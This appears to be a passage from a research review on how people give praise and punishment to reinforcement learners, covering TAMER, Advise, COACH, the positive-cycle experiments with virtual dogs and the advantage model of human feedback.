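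They proposed two explanations. Trainers may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or trainers may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Q-learning adjusts its estimates after a punishment, but the robot may not behave differently until it next reaches the same state.

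Follow-up experiments addressed both possibilities. In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) gave trainers a separate button for encouragement, and the trainers then used the reward channel less for that purpose. For her thesis, Thomaz made Sophie undo its last action after a negative reward when possible, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. This change improved several measures of learning. It also fits her view that punishment means the next action should put things right, whereas a standard reinforcement learner treats it only as a sign that the last action was bad.

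Later studies also found more praise than blame, though not from every trainer. In both Tetris experiments in *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), participants gave more positive than negative reward per step in every condition. This comparison used the total strength of the signals, so frequent but weak praise cannot explain the difference.

Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, tested spoken feedback with 14 pairs of participants. One person in each pair, the teacher, watched a robot that had to deliver a nut to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The teacher could say only "yes" or "no" and believed the robot was listening. The other participant was actually steering the robot, and could hear the teacher but could not see the nut, the squirrel or the bombs.

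Five of the 14 teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no". The other nine showed no significant difference, but the group as a whole clearly said "yes" more often. The researchers had asked the teachers to speak as they would to a two-year-old, which may have made them more encouraging.

The study compared the number of "yes" and "no" responses with an even split, but a neutral judge should give more "yes" than "no" responses to a robot that makes four good moves for every bad one. To show a bias, researchers need to compare the feedback with the quality of the moves. Data from the first quarter of training in the kitchen come closer to such a comparison, although Thomaz and colleagues did not report how many of Sophie's early actions were good.

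Counting words also leaves out how people said them. Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" at a significantly different volume, generally louder. When Knierim and colleagues added loudness, energy and pitch to the feedback that TAMER learned from, it chose more correct actions for three of the four teachers tested. A rare, loud "no" may therefore give the learner more information than several quiet "yes" responses.

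Encouragement also breaks an assumption in Advise, which gives "right" and "wrong" labels equal weight. Suppose a trainer praises 95% of right actions but also 40% of wrong ones, to encourage the learner, and scolds the rest. Praise then multiplies the odds that an action is right by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a scolding divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12. With C set to 0.8, Advise would use a factor of 4 for both, overweighting the praise and underweighting the scolding.

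For an algorithm that treats feedback as reward, generous praise also makes positive cycles more likely.

### Does it matter whether people think they are teaching?

If feedback is only a verdict on an action, trainers should give the same move the same feedback whether or not they expect the learner to use it. Knox and colleagues tested this with undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, who gave feedback to a TAMER agent playing Tetris. The students pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones, and could press up to four times to strengthen the signal.

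Twenty-seven of the participants in the analysis knew that the agent was learning from them. The other 30 believed they were critiquing a recording, but the agent was learning from their feedback too. Most of the researchers expected the teachers to stop responding once the agent played reasonably well, while others thought that teachers would pay more attention and train better agents.

Neither happened. Over 720 piece placements, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. The data favoured no difference over a difference by 4.67 to 1 for feedback frequency and 4.28 to 1 for the agents' final performance.

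This supports TAMER's treatment of feedback as a judgement, but the instructions may have hidden a difference between the groups. They told participants to press a key if the agent "has made a [good/bad] move", which gave them little freedom to withhold feedback. Both groups responded so often that Knox and colleagues changed the wording for their next experiment. The agents' similar scores are also hard to interpret, because TAMER may have produced them despite differences in feedback that the researchers did not measure.

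### Trainers respond to the learner

Participants in the kitchen changed how they taught as they worked out how Sophie learned. Many tried object rewards at first but later dropped them, often explaining that these "did not seem to be working". The algorithm did in fact ignore the choice of object. Many also noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in sudden jumps, usually after starting again, and gave more rewards once they saw that their feedback was helping.

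A learner can influence when its trainer gives guidance by showing which actions it is considering. In one version of the kitchen game, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before it acted, which gave trainers a better idea of when their help would be useful. Thomaz found that they then gave less guidance when Sophie had few options and more when it had many.

In their second experiment, Knox and colleagues had the Tetris agent play worse when the trainer's feedback slowed down. They now asked participants to reward or punish a move only if they felt it was necessary. The agent kept a running measure of how often the trainer responded, in which recent moves counted most. After every piece, it updated two numbers and divided one by the other:

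a ← 0.2a + (1 if the trainer responded, otherwise 0), b ← 0.2b + 1, frequency = a/b.

For a trainer who has responded to every piece for a while, a and b are both 1.25 and the frequency is 1. After one missed piece, a falls to 0.25 and the frequency drops to 0.2, and after a second the frequency is 0.04. The agent therefore reacted almost at once to missed feedback. It picked from five placements, from the one it rated best to the one it rated worst, and a low frequency made it more likely to pick one it rated poorly.

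This reactive group had 30 participants. Another 30 participants trained agents that also played badly at times, but in response to feedback from a matched trainer in the reactive group rather than their own. This separated the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play that follows the trainer's own silence. The remaining 19 participants trained an agent that always made the move it rated best.

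Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than 10 lines a game, because a deliberately bad move hardly stands out when an agent already plays badly. This left 10 people in the reactive group, 10 in the matched group and 16 in the group with ordinary agents. The reactive group gave the most feedback, but its difference from the ordinary group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The conclusion that misbehaviour attracts feedback therefore depends on a small subset of trainers, chosen by how well their agents had learned.

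The extra feedback did not produce better players. In the full sample, agents that always made their best move learned to play significantly better than either of the other groups, even though the researchers tested all the agents without deliberate mistakes. Knox and colleagues suggested that feedback on bad moves helps an agent tell bad placements from mediocre ones, but that it needs to tell good placements from the best. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback. The experiment could not separate these explanations, so it remains unclear whether an agent can benefit from making deliberate mistakes to get more feedback.

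In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2016), Li, Whiteson and colleagues tried to keep trainers involved without making the agent play worse. They analysed data from 51 people who could train a Tetris agent online as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen used the ordinary TAMER interface. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the other 19 saw a graph of its uncertainty about each move.

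| Result | Ordinary interface | Performance shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training | Baseline | 2.2 times more | 1.3 times more |
| Signals given | Baseline | 1.7 times more | 3.9 times more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both displays led people to train longer and give more feedback. The agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty graph received the most feedback and had the lowest average score. But neither group's score differed significantly from the ordinary group's (p = 0.27 for the performance display and 0.24 for uncertainty), so the study does not show that either display changed how well the agents learned.

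The design of the uncertainty graph may explain why more feedback might not help. The agent counted as more certain about a move if the trainer had already given feedback in similar situations, whatever that feedback was, so a trainer could shorten the bar by pressing a key, even the wrong one. Li and colleagues suspected that some people were trying to shrink the bars instead of judging the moves, and their simulations showed that this could produce poor feedback. If they were right, a signal would reflect the trainer's response to the graph as well as their opinion of the action.

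### Could fatigue explain declining feedback?

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* treats a decline in positive feedback over time as a general tendency. Besides fatigue, the cause could be boredom, satisfaction or rising expectations, which would make feedback policy-dependent.

If fatigue were the main cause, feedback should decline over a session whatever the learner does. Thomaz and colleagues had expected participants in the kitchen experiment to lose interest, as Cobot's users had seemed to. Instead, participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and this ratio rose over the first three quarters of training. However, they could stop whenever they wanted and earned more if Sophie did well, so tired trainers may have left before their feedback declined.

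The second Tetris experiment is a more direct test, since a tired trainer should not start responding again just because the agent plays worse. Successful trainers in the reactive group gave more feedback than those with ordinary agents, which counts against fatigue as the only cause. But the evidence is weak, because there were so few people and the result was marginal.

In the study by Li and colleagues, people who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback for longer, and their feedback declined much more slowly than that of the other groups. Physical tiredness cannot easily explain this difference, since these people also pressed the keys most often. Boredom could explain it, because the graph gave them something to work on.

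People who saw the performance graph trained for 5.7 times more steps than the ordinary group but gave only 1.7 times more signals, so they gave less than half as much feedback per step. They may have been tired after so much training, but they could also see from the graph that their agent was doing well.

A more recent study leaves the same ambiguity. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, gave people feedback on their teaching and recorded whether they continued teaching. After the first round of positive feedback, 54% continued in the group whose feedback took account of what they had intended to teach, and 47% in a group whose feedback was based on performance. By the fifth round, the shares had fallen to 29% and 27%. Participants may have been getting tired, or they may have concluded from repeated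 positive feedback that the robot needed no more teaching.

Fatigue probably contributes to the decline in feedback in some settings, but it cannot explain the increase in the kitchen, and it does not easily explain why a graph slowed the decline in Tetris. None of these experiments measured tiredness separately from the amount of feedback. Researchers could measure it by asking trainers how tired they are, or by checking whether they respond more slowly to obvious mistakes late in a session.

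## Do people use praise and punishment as rewards or as messages?

A dog owner who gives a biscuit may expect the dog to repeat the action to get another one, or to understand that the action was correct. In 2015, Ho and colleagues modeled both kinds of learner and looked for feedback that would teach one and mislead the other. They extended the work in 2019 with a longer series of experiments.

### Two learners and one loop

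The reward-maximising learner treats the trainer's feedback f as its reward. In each state it takes the action with the highest value,

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state.

The action-signalling learner starts with a list of policies that the trainer might want, and uses each signal to judge between them. Given the history of the interaction h, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a target policy π* proportional to

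P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

In the 2019 version by Ho and colleagues, the likelihood of feedback f is 1/(1 + e^(−βf)) if π* includes the action and 1/(1 + e^(βf)) if it does not. Feedback therefore multiplies the odds that the action is correct by the ratio of these likelihoods, e^(βf). Their experiments used β = 2, so praise (worth 0.5) multiplies the odds by 2.7, and treats (worth 1) multiply them by 7.4. A scolding divides the odds by 2.7, and silence does not change them. Unlike Advise, this learner gives stronger signals more weight.

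The two learners part only if the maximiser values future feedback and the trainer's signals make some detour profitable, as in a positive cycle.

Suppose the dog on the three-by-three grid stands on tile D, one step from the door. The trainer gives treats (+1) for entering the house, praise (+0.5) for every other correct step, including a step out of the garden, and a scolding (−0.5) for every wrong step. The dog can go right and finish. Or it can go down into the garden, left to B, up to C and right to D again, for feedback of −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. Each lap brings a net gain of 1, and circling forever has a return of

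(−0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³) / (1 − γ⁴).

| Choice on tile D | Return with γ = 0.75 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the house, which ends the task | 1 | 1 |
| Circle through the garden forever | 0.54 | 2.09 |

The maximiser goes through the door when γ = 0.75, the value used in Sophie's kitchen, but circles when γ = 0.9, with the change at about 0.83. The signalling learner goes through the door in both cases, because the treats for going right and the scolding for going down both favour that route.

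Harsher punishment is not always enough. If the trainer gives a shock (−1) for entering the garden, the loop is worth 0.64 at γ = 0.9, less than the door, but 11.9 at γ = 0.99. A time limit may not help either, since a dog with eight steps a day can walk the loop once and still reach the house. The reliable remedy is to reward only arrival at the house, not the steps along the way.

Because the harm depends on the discount factor, Ho and colleagues (2019) define a positive cycle more strictly, as a loop that departs from the target policy and yields a higher return than following it. They prove that a reward maximiser cannot learn the target policy from unchanging feedback that contains such a loop. A trainer who expects the learner to maximise reward should therefore avoid these loops, or remove them once the learner starts repeating them.

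### Twenty-four dogs, one step each

For the first 2015 experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 39 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant judged all 24 possible steps on the grid. A different dog took each step, and no dog started where the previous one had stopped, so participants were not watching one animal learn.

The researchers then added up each person's feedback for a six-step loop that goes up twice and right once along the path, down through two garden tiles, and left to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, with a mean of +1.20.

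This sum assumes that a scolding and a praise cancel out. To check, the researchers asked participants what the dog would prefer. A strict signalling trainer would give two scoldings followed by four praises for this loop, and about nine in ten participants thought the dog would rather have that than nothing. But only 16 thought it would accept one shock for one biscuit, while another 16 thought it would rather have nothing and seven saw no difference. The slider's numbers may therefore make loops with shocks look too attractive.

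The 2019 reanalysis dealt with this by counting a loop through the garden only if the participant's answers implied that the dog would want it. Again, 36 of 39 people produced at least one positive cycle. Ho and colleagues also calculated the best policy for a reward maximiser with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. For 38 of the 39 sets of feedback, that policy led the dog back to a tile it had already visited.

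They also tested whether it mattered that the slider mixed treats with words. Forty new participants used a scale of physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and another 40 used a scale of only milder and stronger scolding and praise. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second produced a positive cycle. People apparently gave biscuits in much the same way as they gave praise.

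In 2015, the researchers grouped participants by the similarity of their feedback and found two clusters of 17 people each and a mixed remainder of five. One cluster rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the signalling model predicts. The other rewarded any step onto the path, even away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Only one participant, who was in the remainder, gave feedback suited to a reward maximiser. A different measure of similarity in 2019 produced groups of 15, 16 and 8, so the two patterns are fairly robust, though their exact sizes depend on the measure.

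The second cluster, which Ho and colleagues call state training, fits neither model. A maximiser would exploit this feedback even more easily, by pacing up and down the path. A signalling learner would conclude that walking away from the door was correct. Most of these participants knew the goal: all but five of the 17 mentioned the house when the researchers asked what the dog should learn. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it which way to walk, or expected it to recognise paths and flowerbeds as kinds of place.

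The instructions may also have encouraged this pattern. Participants had to teach the dogs to enter the house and to stay on the path, and a dog that walks backwards along the path still does the second. Since trainers had only one step to judge from each dog, they could reasonably reward a dog for staying on the path.

### One dog over several days

A trainer who judges isolated steps has no chance to correct a bad incentive. In the second 2015 experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight "days" of up to six steps each. The scripted dog improved until it walked the path perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the six-step loop on day eight. Feedback for the loop still averaged +0.67, and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total.

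Fewer people produced the cycle than in the first experiment, and rewards for correct steps had been falling since day three. Ho and colleagues suggested that some trainers were weaning the dog off rewards. Given enough time, these trainers might have removed the cycle.

In 2019, Ho and colleagues gave 41 people more time with the dog, which now walked the path perfectly for seven days before taking the loop on day twelve. The average total fell to +0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.55, so there was no longer clear evidence of a positive cycle. Participants still rewarded the steps along the path, giving about 0.43 on the slider's scale.

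The researchers point out that other loops may have remained profitable, and that anyone trying to remove the cycle could have removed it much faster. Both points are fair, but the result still weakens the case against reward maximisation. It also fits poorly with the signalling model, in which a correct step is as correct on day twelve as on day two. If feedback measured the advantage of an action, it would shrink as the dog improved. A simpler explanation is that participants expected a bonus based on how the dog performed alone, so they had a reason to get it used to walking without treats.

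### When the dog exploits the praise

A scripted dog cannot learn to exploit a trainer's generous rewards. In the last part of the 2019 article, Ho and colleagues had participants train programs that did learn. There were three experiments with 180 people each, and every participant taught one of six learners for ten days of up to ten steps each.

Two of the six were action-signalling learners. One started with equal probability on all 2,592 possible policies, and the other was limited to policies that would be best if each tile had a fixed value. The other four learners maximised reward. Two of them learned by trial and error, and two had the grid's layout and could plan ahead. In each of these pairs, one learner started out predicting rewards for untried steps.

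The researchers first checked that all six learners could learn the task in the time available. A simulated trainer that punished wrong steps and rewarded only arrival at the house succeeded with every learner. Another, which also praised each correct step, succeeded mainly with the signalling learners.

Human trainers got results like those of the second simulated trainer. In the first of the three experiments, all six kinds of dog learned to stay on the path, but only the signalling dogs reliably went into the house. The maximisers walked back and forth, collecting praise. The planners, which were better at finding loops that earned praise, were harder to train than the dogs that learned by trial and error.

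Participants did not reward the maximisers less for the intermediate steps. In the first experiment, they rewarded the planners slightly more than the trial-and-error learners. The dogs in that experiment took a random step 20% of the time, which might have disguised the looping, but trainers did not withdraw their rewards when the second experiment removed the random steps. In the third experiment, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. The signalling learners again did better.

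These results show that ordinary praise makes a poor reward function for this task, but they are less conclusive about what the trainers meant by it. A person could intend praise as an incentive and fail to foresee the loop, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make this mistake. Participants who saw a dog turn back at the door also had to work out why within at most 100 steps, without having been told how the dog learned.

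Avoiding loops can also be hard work. In 2017, Ho and colleagues described a trainer who feeds a pigeon for each step towards a button. The trainer must also watch for every backward move and punish it enough to cancel the gain from stepping forward again. None of this is necessary if the feedback means "you are on the right track".

### When maximising human reward works

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked which goal a designer should give the learner so that it does what the trainer wants. They expected "positive circuits", loops of behavior that earn more reward than punishment, to be common because people give more praise than blame.

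Earlier designers had chosen low discount factors (γ), such as 0.7 for Cobot, whereas programmers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. To test whether low values were justified, Knox and Stone took models of the feedback that 19 people had given a TAMER agent in Mountain Car, and trained new programs to maximise the predicted feedback. With γ = 1, all 19 programs performed as badly as the task allowed, but each received more predicted praise per attempt than with γ = 0.

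The original trainers had taught a learner that ignored the future, and they might have given different feedback to one that considered it. So the next experiment used live trainers and a new program, VI-TAMER. It predicts feedback as TAMER does, but treats the predictions as rewards and recalculates the value of every state about 40 times per step. This keeps its policy close to the best one for its goal, so if it fails, the likely cause is the goal rather than poor planning.

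In this experiment, 42 people taught a robot frog to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps, and each attempt ended when the frog reached the water. The researchers assigned each trainer a learner with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and learners with a discount factor of 0 did clearly better than those with a discount factor of 1 (p = 0.0006), even with only seven to ten trainers per group. After training, the feedback models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward still produced one.

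When these learners used a γ of 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer of a γ = 0.9 robot complained that only the punishment key seemed to work. The trainers may have been adapting to a robot that pursued praise too strongly. But anyone who judged each step on its merits would also punish a wandering robot more.

The problem eased in a second version of the task, which didn't end when the robot reached the water. The robot instead returned to the start each time, and the learner treated all feedback as one continuous stream. With 20 to 23 trainers per group, success was similar for every discount factor below 1, and the rate of complete success was highest at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time a learner with such a long horizon had learned successfully from live human feedback.

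This works because, if the trainer carries the dog from the house straight back to tile A, entering the door no longer stops it from earning more praise. A lap along the path and through the door now earns 2.5 in four steps, compared with 1 for the loop through the garden. With γ = 0.9, the dog's expected return from tile D is 6.45 for going in and still only 2.09 for circling. The feedback hasn't changed, but a reward-maximising dog now goes through the door, as the trainer wants.

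The margin is narrower for a state trainer who praises any step onto the path. Laps through the door average 0.625 a step and pacing back and forth earns 0.5, so the laps earn more only because of the treats at the door.

Feedback evidently taught some learners with long horizons where the goal was as well as how to walk there, which a label for each step cannot do. Knox and Stone tested the robots that had learned to reach the water by starting them from each of ten squares off the usual route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten. When they blocked the route near its end, nine of these 19 found a way round, compared with one robot at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1, and none at γ below 0.9. The comparison is complicated because the groups may have explored different squares during training.

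This success depended on planning over the whole grid, which is impossible in most real tasks. When the program updated mainly the squares near its current position, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspected that praise was again responsible, because it had given explored squares positive values while unexplored squares remained at zero, so the robot stayed where it was. They recommended short horizons for the applications of the time and research on long horizons in continuing tasks.

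### Showing trainers what the learner has learned

People might train a reward maximiser better if they could see how their feedback changed it. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, gave trainers a "brain scanner" that displayed the learner's current action values and planned steps. Half the trainers also saw a preview of how the display would change as they moved the feedback slider. No trainer saw the update rule, so the study tests whether it helps to watch a learner, not whether it helps to know how it works.

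The task used a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to go right from every tile, but it started on the tile next to the door and returned there whenever it went through. To teach it about the other tiles, the trainer first had to get it to walk away from the door. If the trainer only marked each step as right or wrong, the dog would soon rarely leave the last tile. To succeed, the trainer usually had to withhold praise for a correct step, punish a correct step, or reward a wrong one.

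After exclusions, 749 people each trained three dogs, with up to 40 steps per dog. Four kinds of dog used Q-learning with different discount factors. The other two kinds used simple signalling rules, one adding up the feedback for each action and the other averaging it.

| Learner | Success without preview | Success with preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 47% | 51% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
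| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 35% | 37% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 25% | 22% |
| Signalling, sum of feedback | 33% | 30% |
| Signalling, average of feedback | 26% | 27% |

Chuang and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher who knew the rule and could give rewards of any size would teach all these Q-learners equally fast. They concluded that people expect a learner to respond to the latest feedback and ignore the future. The preview made no significant difference to success, though trainers who succeeded with it needed slightly fewer steps.

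The discount-factor results match those of the earlier experiments, but the signalling learners did surprisingly badly, probably because they retain old feedback. Suppose a trainer punishes the dog twice (−1 each time) for going right, to drive it away from the door, and later rewards the same step with +1. The Q-learner with γ = 0 gives each new signal a weight of 0.9, so its estimate jumps from −0.99 to 0.80. The learner that adds up feedback still has a total of −1, and the one that averages has −0.33, so both continue to avoid the step. These two learners assume that the trainer's signals always describe the same target policy, but a good trainer in this task has to send signals that describe different policies at different times.

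This is the best evidence that people can use feedback to steer what a learner does. When Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the feedback each participant had given for each action, none of the simulated learners learned the task, so participants had been changing their feedback during training. But even with the easiest dogs, participants succeeded only about half the time. Every participant saw the brain scanner, so the study cannot show whether people would have done worse without it. The researchers also excluded 203 dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, the average for an ideal teacher, because they attributed those results to luck or misunderstanding, though some of these dogs may have had good teachers.

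### Punishment as a message

*Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, reports four experiments on what people expect of punishment. Participants thought that a punishment that imposed no loss but had a clear message would work as well as one that imposed a loss, and in some situations they preferred it. If punishment worked only by imposing a loss, the first kind should have no effect. Participants also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected people to learn more when the intention behind it was easier to infer. These findings don't show whether the punished person changes.

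In earlier psychological studies by Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues review, learners took praise well when they believed the teacher did not know their ability. When they believed the teacher did know it, they took praise badly and criticism well, presumably because praise for an easy success suggests low expectations. A reward with a fixed value could not switch between positive and negative in this way.

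Still, the message probably depends on the reward. If signals of approval were arbitrary, people could just as easily use a shock to mean "correct" and a biscuit to mean "wrong". Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such a convention seems unlikely, that trainers may often use feedback as both reward and message, and that some situations might lead people to think purely in terms of incentives.

### What did the dogs contribute?

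Ho and colleagues chose dogs because most people know how to treat them but do not credit them with sophisticated reasoning. That choice should favour the reward hypothesis, since a trainer who thinks a dog works only for treats has little reason to send it messages. This makes the positive cycles more surprising.

But participants may have brought habits from dog training to the experiment. Owners praise small steps, say "good dog" freely and cut back on treats once the animal behaves. The experiment with the child suggests that the cycles do not depend on dogs, but children also receive plenty of praise for small steps. No experiment in the 2019 article used a learner that participants knew to be a robot or software. Knox and Stone did use a robot, but their instructions compared the task to training a dog or another animal.

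The dog may matter mainly because of what people assume about the learner's other motives. The programs in these experiments maximized only feedback, with no penalty for effort. A real dog might prefer a short walk to a long one, or want to get indoors. The loop through the garden earns a net 1 for four steps, so if the effort of each step subtracts 0.25, the dog gains nothing by circling. For such a dog, praise at every step and treats at the door may work well as rewards.

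## Does the same action get the same feedback as the learner improves?

TAMER and Advise assume that a trainer gives an action the same feedback however well the learner is behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing people a virtual dog taking the same step and varying only what the dog had done before. They used this design because fatigue could explain a simple decline in praise.

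### One step, three histories

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Wang (2020), one of the experimenters, describes the grid in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* as two rows of five tiles. The dog started in the bottom row, one tile in from the left. The yellow tile was in the bottom right corner, with two green tiles in between.

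A "bad" dog walked straight across the grass and reached the goal in three steps. A "good" dog avoided the grass by going up, along the top row and down to the goal, which took five steps. An "alright" dog also avoided the grass, but it went left into the corner before going up, so it took seven.

The experimenters told participants that the dog already behaved in one of these ways because of earlier training, and showed them examples. Each participant then trained a dog for three episodes and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. The dog followed a script, so the ratings had no effect on it. In the first two episodes, its behavior was bad, passable or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the passable route. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the groups' ratings of the first step of that episode, which was to the left.

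| Group | First two episodes | Third episode | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Passable | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Passable | Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | Passable | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The improving group differed significantly from both the steady and degrading groups (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), which did not differ significantly from each other. The improving group's median was much higher than its mean, so most of its participants praised the step but some must have punished it.

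The published conference paper and an earlier version give the same figures, but neither they nor Wang's thesis give the number of participants. The test result for the steady group would need about 13 people or more, and the means and standard deviations suggest about 15 to 20 in each group. With groups of that size, a 28-point gap between the improving and steady groups is convincing, but smaller differences are not.

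Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference in ratings. The routes differ in length, so by the critical step the improving group had rated 6 steps, the degrading group 10 and the steady group 14. The average rating fell in the same order, which is consistent with fatigue. But moving a slider 14 times should not tire anyone much, and a tired person would be more likely to leave the slider at zero than drag it to a punishment.

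### Feedback as advantage

In the model that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, feedback is the advantage: the action value Q minus the state value V.

Suppose a dog at a fork has three possible actions, with action values of 0, 5 and 10, and already behaves perfectly everywhere else. The fork's state value, V, is about 0 if the dog almost always chooses the worst action there and about 10 if it almost always chooses the best.

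| What the dog usually does | V | Feedback for the worst action (0) | Feedback for the middling action (5) | Feedback for the best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| The middling action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| The best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer praises the middling action if the dog is bad and scolds it if the dog is good, even though its action value is always 5. The dog's habitual action always gets zero feedback.

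Praise for the best action fades gradually. If the dog chooses the best action with probability p and the worst action otherwise, then V = 10p and the advantage of the best action is 10 − 10p. Praise starts at 10, then falls to 5 when the dog is right half the time and to 1 when it is right nine times out of ten. The advantage of the middling action is 5 − 10p, which turns negative once the dog chooses the best action more than half the time.

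Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback this way. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, they reduce praise as the animal adopts a behaviour, match the strength of their response to the size of the improvement, and reward an imperfect action only until the animal can do better. This last technique is called policy shaping, but it is unrelated to the paper of that name that introduced Advise. Rewarding imperfect actions gives the learner a direction to move in even when the target behaviour is still far off. Reducing praise also saves effort, because the trainer can stop responding once the learner behaves well.

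### Why did the unchanged dog get the lowest rating?

The advantage model explains why participants praised a dog that had stopped walking on the grass, but it fits the other two groups less well. A dog that always goes left has an advantage of zero for going left, so under the model the steady group should have left the slider in the middle, and the degrading group should have given the lowest ratings.

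We can calculate how large these differences should be from the first dog example, which has rewards of 10 for reaching the goal and −4 for each tile of grass, and a discount factor of 0.9. From the start, the bad route has a return of 0.5, the passable route 5.3 and the good route 6.6. The step to the left then has an advantage of +4.8 for the bad dog, 0 for the passable dog and −1.2 for the good dog.

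On these numbers, the model predicts only a small gap between the steady and degrading groups. The observed gap is in the opposite direction, but it is 7.5 points, about one standard error if each group had 15 to 20 people, so the reversed order could be chance. The steady group's average of −18.3 is less likely to be chance, because it differs significantly from zero (p < 0.01).

The simplest alternative is that participants had a fixed standard and added some credit for improvement. The experimenters had asked for the fastest route, which did not include going left. A trainer who judged each step only by whether it was on that route would have punished the dog for going left in all three groups, so only the praise in the improving group needs to be explained by the dog's history.

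Participants may also have compared the dog with how it should have behaved by then. Wang suggests that trainers become disappointed when a learner stays at the same level for a long time, and may start to punish behaviour they used to accept. The steady dog had not responded to two episodes of training, so this account correctly predicts that it would be rated lowest. It differs from the advantage model, which uses the learner's current behaviour as the standard, because a disappointed trainer's standard keeps rising even if the learner does not improve.

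Annoyance would produce much the same result. A trainer who has scolded a dog twice for going left may scold it harder the third time. The rating then depends on the trainer's earlier feedback as well as on the dog's policy. The experiment cannot separate these two influences, because everyone who saw the first two episodes also rated them.

The word "bad" may have lowered expectations before training began. Participants who had just given walking on grass the lowest rating on the slider may also have found any other step good by comparison.

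All these accounts make feedback depend on what happened earlier, so the experiment is evidence against the assumption that every trainer's feedback follows a fixed function H(s, a). It is much weaker evidence for the advantage formula. In the 2019 experiment by Ho and colleagues, trainers kept rewarding correct steps after the steps' advantage had fallen to zero, which conflicts with the formula. Wang, who helped to develop the model, accepts that the advantage function cannot represent human feedback perfectly.

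### An algorithm for policy-dependent feedback

COACH is an actor-critic algorithm that uses the trainer's feedback f in place of the critic's δ, which is itself an estimate of the advantage. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each action the learner changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s).

Moving the parameters θ along the gradient ∇π(a | s) makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(a | s) makes up for the learner having fewer chances to learn about actions it rarely takes. As before, α is the step size.

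MacGlashan and colleagues derived this rule from a standard theorem about policy gradients. The rule converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for each action satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s).

Here v(s) can be any number, as long as it is the same for every action in state s. The advantage is the special case where v(s) = V(s).

The choice of v(s) makes no difference because the action probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the dog at the fork chooses each of the three actions equally often, so that V is 5 and the advantages are −5, 0 and +5. A stern trainer gives −10, −5 and 0 instead. Each scolding makes the dog less likely to repeat that action, so the best action, which is never scolded, becomes more likely. If the policy uses a softmax to turn a score for each action into probabilities, the average change in each score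 is exactly the same for both trainers.

COACH can therefore work even if the advantage model is wrong about the steady group. A trainer who rates the unchanged dog 18 points too low does no harm on average if they rate every other action from the same tile too low by the same amount, because COACH depends on the difference between one action and another. The experiment is evidence against TAMER's assumption, but it did not test the one COACH depends on, because it compared ratings of a single action across three dogs.

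Learning can also suffer because many interfaces record only +1 or −1, which at best gives the sign of the advantage, not its size. In a pilot study, Wang found that very frequent feedback could destabilise learning, and notes that this can happen when feedback gives only the sign and the learner uses a trace to pass credit back to earlier actions.

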